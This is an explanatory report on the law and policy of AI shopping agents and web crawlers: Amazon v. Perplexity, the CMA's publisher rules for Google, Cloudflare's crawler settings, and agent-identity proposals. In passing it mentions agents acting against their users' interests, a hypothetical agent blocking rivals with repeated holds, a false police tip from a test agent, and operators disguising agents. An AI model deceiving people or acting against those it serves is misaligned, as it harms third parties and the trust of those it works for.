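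Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, dates the start of the public fight to November 2025. Amazon sued that month, relying on two anti-hacking laws. To win under the federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), it had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- had no authorisation, or went beyond the access it had
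- obtained information by doing so
- took that information from a "protected computer"
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

The other law, known as the CDAFA, is California's counterpart and defines access more broadly.

On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues and depends partly on who seems likely to win. The judge found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that customers letting the Assistant into their accounts did not change this.

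### Why the appeals court lifted the order

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back. It based its decision on the first item in the list, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The judges read "access" as entering a computer system itself. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, and they took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon. The law could apply to Perplexity, which is a company, but only if Perplexity rather than the customer had entered Amazon's system.

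To settle that, the court looked at how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

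This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier decision against a company whose software acted for Facebook users. Cooley explains that in *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent.

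The California claim failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less obvious because California's law also covers a person who causes access, and Perplexity's servers issue the instructions for each step. The court still held that the customer was the relevant person under both laws.

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them either. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

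### No duty to declare an agent

The Ninth Circuit did not find that an AI agent has a duty to declare itself, and neither Cooley nor McCarthy reports such a duty. The court's reasoning did not depend on one, because if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, that is true whether the Assistant identifies itself in every request or looks like an ordinary browser.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide either. Concealment might have mattered more if the court had gone on to consider whether the access was authorised. The judges also limited their holding to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the evidence before them, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

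A duty to declare could still come from a contract. In a footnote, the court wrote that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access to Amazon.com" through terms of service for its users. A shop could therefore require customers to use only agents that identify themselves. But its agreement is with the customer, so the shop might have to act against someone it wants to keep as a customer, or find grounds to hold the agent's operator liable too. A newspaper whose articles are open to anyone may have more trouble showing that a visitor agreed to its terms.

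### How far the ruling depends on the design of the agent

According to Cooley, the outcome could have been different if the operator had exercised more control over the agent or if the operator's servers had communicated directly with the website. The firm advises developers that agents carry more risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

Many agents don't run on the user's machine. Google-Agent runs on Google's machines, and user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User send their requests from their operators' servers. The ruling doesn't make these operators liable, but they can't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. The fetches in the August 2025 dispute are in a similar position if, as both Cloudflare's and Perplexity's accounts suggest, they came from machines other than the user's.

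An operator that runs its agent in the customer's own browser has a better defence under the CFAA than one that hosts its agent, but the agent is harder for a site to identify. A site can often recognise a hosted agent by its operator's published addresses or its signature. An agent in the customer's browser uses the customer's own connection and may look like Chrome.

### Support, doubts and later filings

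McCarthy had called the district court's ruling a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. He welcomed the appeals court's decision, which he thought replaced bad precedent with better, but he described it as narrow and warned that Perplexity might face liability on other grounds.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, had more doubts. The decision encourages courts to examine exactly what an operator does to help its users. Past some line, the operator rather than the user is the one acting, but Goldman calls that line undefined and "currently invisible". He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

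Goldman compares the case with one that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software. As he reads the facts, which remain unclear, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG helped by relaying their purchase requests through many IP addresses. Under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had a remedy only against the brokers. Alternatively, the older case may suggest that Amazon can beat Perplexity on a different legal theory.

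Goldman sees no easy answer on policy. If every website could bar agents by contract, people would risk legal trouble whenever they failed to check a site's terms. But Amazon had made its objection to Perplexity's agent clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't back that objection. He adds that websites need the power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim too much of that power.

The court considered only two statutes and one agent, at a preliminary stage, and a differently designed agent could lead to a different result even under those statutes. Some press coverage went further than the decision. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that retailers and publishers face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

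Amazon asked for a rehearing in August (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). It wanted the full Ninth Circuit, rather than a panel of its judges, to reconsider the order, and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

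Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the alleged misstatement concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the fact on which the ruling depended.

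Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

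The notice relies on the contract that the Ninth Circuit left untouched. It also suggests that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without a declaration. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy things for customers "should operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part. An agent that operated openly could therefore still be refused access.

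### One visit by Googlebot, several uses

Googlebot identifies itself by name, and a site can verify this by checking the request's IP address against those Google publishes. But Google can use one copy of a page in several ways, which is the difficulty for publishers.

Suppose Googlebot fetches the newspaper's article about the washing-machine recall and Google adds it to its search index. When somebody searches for the machine, Google can show a link to the article. Google can also use the text to ground an AI-generated answer at the top of the results, and to train or fine-tune a model.

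*Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes AI features inside Google Search from Google's other AI services. The Search features include AI Overviews, which are generated summaries, and AI Mode. The other services include the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, through which other companies use Google's models.

| Use of the article | How the newspaper can refuse it |
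|---|---|
| Links in search results | Keep the article out of Google's search index |
| Grounding for AI features in Search | A control that the CMA requires, available for single pages by March 2027 |
| Training and fine-tuning for AI features in Search | A control that the CMA requires, which Google may provide through Google-Extended |
| Training and grounding for Google's other AI services | Google-Extended, with one setting for both |

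Every use in the table can begin with the same request from Googlebot, so even an honest label for the crawler can't distinguish them.

### What the UK requires of Google

The CMA can impose conduct requirements on a company it has designated as having "strategic market status", a form of entrenched market power. It designated Google in general search in October 2025 and imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June 2026. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December. The controls for single pages take effect on 3 March 2027, because Google said it needed nine months to build them.

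Under the requirement, Google must let publishers withhold pages from the AI uses in the table without losing their place in ordinary search results. Google may not demote a page because its publisher has withheld it, or retaliate outside the UK. The protection covers publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers that Google shows to users in the UK.

A refusal leaves two large gaps. Google doesn't have to remove pages that it has already added to a model, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain the publisher's pages, such as an archive like Common Crawl's. It may not get round a refusal in other ways, for instance by paying another company to crawl the site. Many publishers objected to the exception for open datasets. The CMA replied that its concern was with pages that Google collects through its own crawling, and that open datasets are available to anyone.

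Google must also explain how it uses publishers' pages in generative AI and what each control covers. This is a legal duty to disclose purposes. The Ninth Circuit did not find such a duty for Perplexity's agent. Google's duty applies only to that company and covers general explanations, not individual visits. Publishers asked the CMA to make Google disclose how often it crawls their pages and for what purpose, but the CMA did not add this requirement. The CMA also lets Google withhold commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm the company's legitimate interests, though Google must tell the CMA when it does so.

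Publishers do get information about their readers. Google has to report how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click on them, separately from its overall Search figures. It also has to label visitors who arrive from an AI feature, so that publishers can judge what those visitors are worth.

The compliance reports bear more directly on whether Google does what it says. Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. Each report must explain what Google did to make sure the controls work and how it avoided acquiring withheld pages by another route. Google also had to submit a plan describing its internal policies and the technical measures it would use to monitor and enforce them.

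Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, which Google called inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided against an audit, but it can still demand information, commission a report from an outside expert or open an investigation if it has concerns. These powers give it access to evidence that no website can get from a server log or a signature, although at first it will rely mostly on Google's own account.

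### The argument over separate crawlers

The CMA also considered ordering Google to use one crawler for search and another for generative AI. Many publishers and Cloudflare preferred this.

Lee and Becker set out Cloudflare's case for separate crawlers in July 2026. Separate crawlers let a site's owner see why each one is visiting and decide which to admit. A crawler that serves both search and AI training forces a small site to accept training or disappear from search. They argue that this favours established search companies and gives newer competitors a reason to be evasive as they try to catch up. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers by purpose, also told the CMA that controls inside Google would not produce the same usable data.

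Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt its search service and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft, which runs its own mixed crawler, also told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

The CMA concluded that the two remedies would be about equally effective and that separation would cost more. Even a small extra load on each site adds up across Google's index. Publishers pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers, but the CMA considered these a poor guide to the cost of separation. It cited an outside estimate that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Googlebot-Image made 3.3% and Google's other crawlers 4.3%.

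Publishers doubted Google's cost estimates, with some reason. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), Google said in February that a separate opt-out from AI Overviews would be a major engineering project, but one appeared in June. Google also objected to providing control over fine-tuning, then told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control to do so. Neither example shows that a second crawler on Googlebot's scale would be cheap. The CMA used Google's figures only for their broad magnitude, alongside other evidence.

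The CMA has the stronger argument on whether separating Google's crawlers would prove more about Google's conduct. It wrote that "Crawler separation would still require monitoring of Google's systems", because Google could pass pages from its search crawler to its AI teams internally.

Separation would still let publishers refuse a crawler at their own server and let anyone see from the logs how much crawling Google attributed to each purpose, neither of which controls allow. If Google were later found to have trained on pages from its search crawler, that would also be much clearer evidence of a false declaration than it is with a crawler that openly serves both purposes.

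Neither remedy guarantees a free choice. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to leave AI Overviews because so many people now read the overviews instead of following the links below. The CMA said it would watch how the requirement affects publishers' bargaining position and bring forward further measures if necessary.

### Cloudflare's September rule

Cloudflare had planned to put pressure on companies that run mixed crawlers without waiting for a regulator. Lee and Becker announced on 1 July that, from 15 September, Cloudflare would apply to each crawler the most restrictive rule that covered any of its purposes. If a customer blocked training, Cloudflare would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot unless the customer opted out. Google, Apple and Microsoft would have had to separate their crawlers by purpose or lose access to those sites.

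The rule did not take effect in that form. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that Cloudflare introduced a different set of choices on 15 September:

| Customer's setting for training | Crawlers used only for training, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
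| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

The most restrictive purpose now determines how a crawler is treated only under the two Block settings. Cloudflare converted existing blocks on training into the robots.txt request, so customers who had chosen them did not suddenly disappear from Google. This would explain why servers in Elbeyoglu's figures refused Googlebot no more often in October than in July. Cloudflare's documentation added to the confusion, because a page last updated on 1 July still described the original plan when Rijo checked it.

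Cloudflare may have changed course because, under the July plan, many sites that refuse training could have lost search traffic they wanted to keep. According to Rijo, 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network refuse training, but fewer than 1% refuse search.

The new approach had begun to take shape on 21 August. PPC Land lists four conditions that Cloudflare set for a mixed crawler to keep its access to sites that disallow training:

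- It must respect a no-training request in robots.txt.
- Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- Its operator must show each site which of its pages were available for training, along with data on search results.
- Its operator must be able to demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

The second and fourth conditions resemble what the CMA requires of Google. The third goes further by requiring an account of individual pages. PPC Land wrote in August that no major operator offered such an account.

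Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The three companies' crawlers are the ones that stay admitted under Disallow AI Training. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, but that Bing does not yet support the robots.txt request, with Microsoft aiming for early 2027. Cloudflare therefore appears to have labelled Bingbot Accountable before the crawler could meet the first of the August conditions. Until it does, a site that wants to be sure of keeping its pages out of Microsoft's training would have to block Bingbot entirely.

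Cloudflare concedes, in a passage that Rijo quotes, that robots.txt alone can't reveal a crawler's identity or purpose, or keep it out. Cloudflare's network can check crawlers' identities and block them. But the three Accountable crawlers still receive the page, as Rijo points out, and Cloudflare relies on their operators to honour the request. Cloudflare plans to report on operators' behaviour through Radar, but it has no legal power to inspect Google's training records. It could withdraw Googlebot's Accountable label and block it, though fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's customers have chosen to do without search.

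## What false declarations would mean for agent governance

If Google broke its promises about training, Cloudflare could block Googlebot, because it can identify Googlebot's requests. Several proposals for governing AI agents depend on recognising them in the same way. These proposals would give agents identifiers that help people investigate incidents, limit abuse, assign liability and count agents.

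### What the proposals would record

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Instances need their own IDs because the same system can behave differently for different users, or after an attacker hijacks one session. Each ID would contain a unique string and other information, such as earlier incidents, test results or the name of the deployer, the company running the system. The deployer could write and sign the ID.

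Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an ID: it must arrive unaltered, it must come from its claimed author, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encryption and signatures help with the first three, but a false purpose is a problem of trust in the author.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add two kinds of record. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. Certification supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and what data it collects. A certificate about data collection would come close to verifying a declared purpose, but the certifier would need access to the operator's systems and have to check them again whenever they changed.

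In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper, South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons, so that a person can give an agent a signed permission with limits. An identity provider vouches for the person, who vouches for the agent's authority. A site could then check what the user had allowed, but not whether the agent would keep to it.

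NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could use existing standards to identify their software and AI agents, limit what those agents can do and link their actions to a responsible person. An employer can vouch for the agents on its own network because it installed them, but a newspaper has no such knowledge of a stranger's agent that visits its website.

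According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to say whether agent IDs and delegation systems would work at scale.

These proposals have four main uses, and false declarations affect each one differently:

| Use | The operator's name is false | Only the purpose is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an incident | The trail leads to the wrong company | The trail still leads to the operator |
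| Limiting one abusive user | The limit may hit another operator's users | The limit works if it depends on conduct |
| Assigning liability | The claim names the wrong defendant | Claims over damage survive, but a breach of agreed purpose may stay hidden |
| Counting agents | Counts by operator are wrong | Counts by purpose are wrong |

### Tracing an incident

Suppose a marketplace for used goods finds that an agent keeps renewing a hold on a washing machine, so that nobody else can buy it. Doctorow (2026), in *Agents vs ecommerce*, mentions repeated holds as one way shoppers cheat with agents. The marketplace can take the operator's name, the instance's ID and the time from its log, and ask the operator which account was responsible.

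This works only if the ID is unique. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for details such as a model's version, which every agent from the same release shares. If the marketplace had logged only the version, any of the operator's customers might have been responsible.

If the operator's name is false, the company that receives the complaint can search its records and find no such instance. That helps clear the company, but the marketplace still doesn't know who sent the agent. A signature check during the visit would have caught most impostors, so the danger is greatest at sites that accept unsigned names.

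A false purpose does much less harm than a false identity. If an agent falsely tells a marketplace that it is comparing prices, the marketplace can still find the agent's operator, and the false statement becomes further evidence against whoever made it.

Some incidents involve many instances. In an example from Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal, one instance in an influence campaign creates many others, each targeting a different person. If each new instance's ID links to the instance that created it, an investigator can trace the chain back to the original user. This works only if the deployer has recorded the links and is willing to share them.

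### Limiting one abusive user

The marketplace may not need to know the cheat's name if it can stop that person from placing more holds. This is difficult when thousands of people use the same agent. Cloudflare says its best response to a known attack is often to block everything from the same source, which on an agent platform could shut out every user, "even honest ones who just want to order pizza".

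Bryan Becker of Cloudflare discussed the problem in the company's post *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), which is mainly about agents that run on their operators' machines, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) that a website often sees only the agent and not the person behind it. The website then bears the cost when a purchase is disputed, or when the agent reads an article without anyone seeing an advertisement.

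Becker proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which the relationship between a user and a site, and the security duties of everyone involved, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A shop should be able to recognise customers who use an agent, and hold them accountable, as if they had come in person. Becker also wants sites to be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

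Cloudflare's customers can already use a Hashed User ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. The same account produces the same hash each time, so the site can block it without learning the account holder's name.

The marketplace still relies on the operator to manage its accounts honestly. If the operator lets one person open fifty accounts, that person can appear as fifty users. Privacy depends on how the operator computes the code. If every site receives the same code for a user, sites can combine their records of that user's visits. A separate code for each site would prevent this, but a person blocked by one shop could start over at the next.

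If a marketplace blocks agents based on their conduct, a false declaration of purpose makes little difference, because the marketplace can see the repeated holds whatever the agent declares. It matters more if the marketplace sets limits by purpose, for example by letting research agents read more pages than shopping agents.

Cloudflare also announced a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation", which will take the question of agents' identity to the IETF. Rijo reports that the coalition's members are unnamed, so outsiders can't yet tell whether agents' operators and small websites have a say. Cloudflare sells bot management, so it has an interest in the outcome. Becker's post separately discusses agents that run in a user's own browser. There may be no central operator handling that traffic, so a site would need another source for a user identifier.

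### Assigning liability

An AI agent can't be sued, so a legal claim has to be made against a person or company. Chan and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that more than one may be responsible. For example, if an employee's agent causes harm at work, the employee, the managers who reviewed the agent's actions and the employer could all be partly responsible.

The operator's name may therefore not be enough to identify who directed an agent. Companies rent agents from platforms and offer them to their own customers. Lee notes in *The age of agents* that a bot's owner is no longer the only one directing it. A signature may identify only the platform, as with Amazon's AgentCore. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one who had accessed Amazon. Techdirt comments that the hard part is figuring out which person did the accessing.

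Delegation records could help show whether the user or the operator was responsible. If the user in the marketplace example had permitted the agent to buy a washing machine for up to $300, and the agent had placed repeated holds to keep rivals away, the record would support the user's claim that they hadn't asked for the holds. If the record showed that the user had told the agent to keep renewing the hold, the operator would have the better defence.

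These records would also help when nobody instructed an agent to deceive. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents to brokers and other human representatives, who may act on incomplete information and against their clients' interests. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test with no outside user, so a complete record would have traced it to Anthropic.

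How a false declared purpose affects liability depends on the legal claim. The marketplace can prove its loss from what the agent did. If a publisher has licensed its articles for search only, its claim depends entirely on how the operator used them. The publisher may know whom to sue but lack evidence that the operator trained a model on the articles.

### Counting agents

Governments might also want to know how many agents are at work and where. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that statistics based on agent identifiers could show to what extent agents operate in high-risk settings.

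When one company's agent impersonates another's, the total number of agent visits in these statistics stays the same and only the breakdown by operator changes. Undeclared automation distorts the statistics more, because the agent's visits are recorded as a person's.

False declarations would distort any statistics broken down by purpose, such as Cloudflare's traffic statistics. A regulator could instead count agents by the type of site they visit. For example, a bank can report how many agents that identify themselves tried to move money, without relying on their stated purpose.

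### When an honest declaration pays

All of these uses work better if operators declare their agents honestly, and whether that is in an operator's interest comes down to a comparison:

```
Honesty pays if  D > H - p × L
```

D is the value of the access an operator gets with an honest declaration, and H is the value of the access it gets by hiding or misstating something. The chance of discovery is p, and L is what the operator loses if it is discovered.

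Suppose an operator wants its agent to shop at 100 stores, and access to each is worth one unit to the operator. Eighty stores admit the agent under its own name, and 95 admit it when it looks like an ordinary customer, so hiding gains the operator 15 units. If the operator loses 60 units when the agent is discovered, perhaps because many of the stores use the same content delivery network, the operator does better by being honest only if the chance of discovery is above 25%.

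Mistakes by websites raise that threshold. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites sometimes block agents they mistake for scrapers. If an honest agent has a 10% chance of suffering the same 60-unit loss, the chance of catching a dishonest one must be above 35%.

The gain from declaring a false purpose may be smaller. Based on the November scan of robots.txt files, an operator that passed off a training crawler as a search crawler might gain access to about eight more sites in every hundred. With the same loss of 60 units, a 14% chance of discovery would be enough to deter this. But the evidence of training is inside the operator's systems, so the real chance of discovery may be lower.

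These examples use invented values, and nobody has measured the quantities they compare for a real operator. The census of merchant sites did not send an undeclared client for comparison. In the cloaking study, sites served Anthropic's genuine fetcher most of the pages they had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. A recognised operator may therefore lose much less by being honest than an unknown one would.

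In autumn 2026, many sites began refusing agents altogether. Users of Muse, Grok, dots and other agents could no longer carry out tasks on several leading websites, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Williams Sonoma banned outside shopping agents and, as KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports, looked set to allow only its own, Olive.

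At a site that refuses every agent, declaring honestly brings no access, so only the risk of discovery discourages hiding. The bank's security worries may be well founded, but its refusal still makes an honest declaration less attractive. Agents that hide can also be blocked. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon could not use robots.txt against Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list there, but Amazon still blocked it.

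Other shops gave companies more reason to be open about their agents. Meta reached agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of stores to agents. Meta can negotiate with large retailers, and it could lose those agreements if a false declaration were discovered. A start-up has less to offer retailers and fewer agreements to lose, so it is more likely to benefit from hiding.

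Cloudflare is trying to change both sides of the comparison. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare says that declaring an agent's identity "should reduce friction" with sites that want its business, and that bots which abuse trust will lose their verified status. Reducing friction raises D and the threat of losing verified status raises L, but neither raises p, the chance of discovery.

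### Gatekeepers and small operators

Identification also gives power to whoever decides which identities to accept. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects to Cloudflare's approval programme. A bot's operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, so an honest research project may send too few requests to qualify. Cloudflare also removes bots from its list if they become inactive.

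Browserbase compares a signed identity to a passport and acknowledges that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Large operators can build those partnerships more easily.

Doctorow argues that many shops profit from making prices hard to compare, through hidden fees and prices set by surveillance, so they were always going to block agents that compare them. On this view, labelling an agent honestly makes a useful tool easier to block. The agreements with Meta are evidence against the strongest version of his argument, although a shop that negotiates access can also negotiate limits on what the agent may compare.

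Defenders of identification point out that any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature without using Cloudflare's list, so an operator that Cloudflare has not approved can still prove who it is. Cloudflare also says BotBase is meant to record facts about all known bots, not only approved ones. This partly answers the objection, but a small operator still needs sites to notice its signature and act on it.

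Chan and colleagues (2024) propose a more generous rule. They recommend only limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where an agent could have a large effect, such as by making payments. Services could slow down instances that have no ID but should still let them in, which would give newcomers a way to build a record. The sites that blocked agents in October chose a much stricter policy.

### Anonymity and private proofs

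People can read most websites without giving their names. They could lose some of that anonymity if every agent had to identify its user. A newspaper, for example, might learn which articles each reader's agent had opened.

Chan and colleagues replied in a 2025 paper that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. Alternatively, the agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. The first option protects users only if the intermediary keeps its records secure.

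Cloudflare and several browser makers announced a project on private proofs in June 2026. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) describes its aim as a protocol for verifying legitimate visits by both people and AI agents. In a press release that Pipeline reprinted, Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that automated traffic already threatens anonymity by pushing sites towards identity checks and invasive tracking. If he is right, doing nothing won't protect anonymous readers either.

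The project's proofs are called PACT. According to Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a site that already knows a person from a login or past purchases can issue Private Access Control Tokens. Privacy Pass, an existing protocol for such proofs, shows how a token can vouch for someone without naming them:

1. The user's software creates a random number and disguises it mathematically.
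2. A site that knows the user signs the disguised number.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The software gives the number and signature to a second site, which checks them and refuses to accept the same number again.

The first site never saw the undisguised number, so it can't recognise the token later. The second site learns that an issuer it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not who the visitor is. If issuers give each person only a few tokens a day, sites can limit abuse without tracking anyone.

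This protection makes identification less useful for other purposes. The marketplace could limit the number of holds, but the token would not help it trace the person behind them or bring a claim. A token also doesn't verify an agent's purpose.

PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's own warning in April about another limit: "Once the infrastructure exists to verify anonymous proofs, what gets proven can expand." PC Gamer gives the example of a site that accepts only visitors with a Google account. Visitors' names would stay private, but people without an account could not get in. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls for an open system in which the visitor's software keeps control. The cryptography doesn't guarantee that, because it doesn't limit what an issuer may demand before signing a token.
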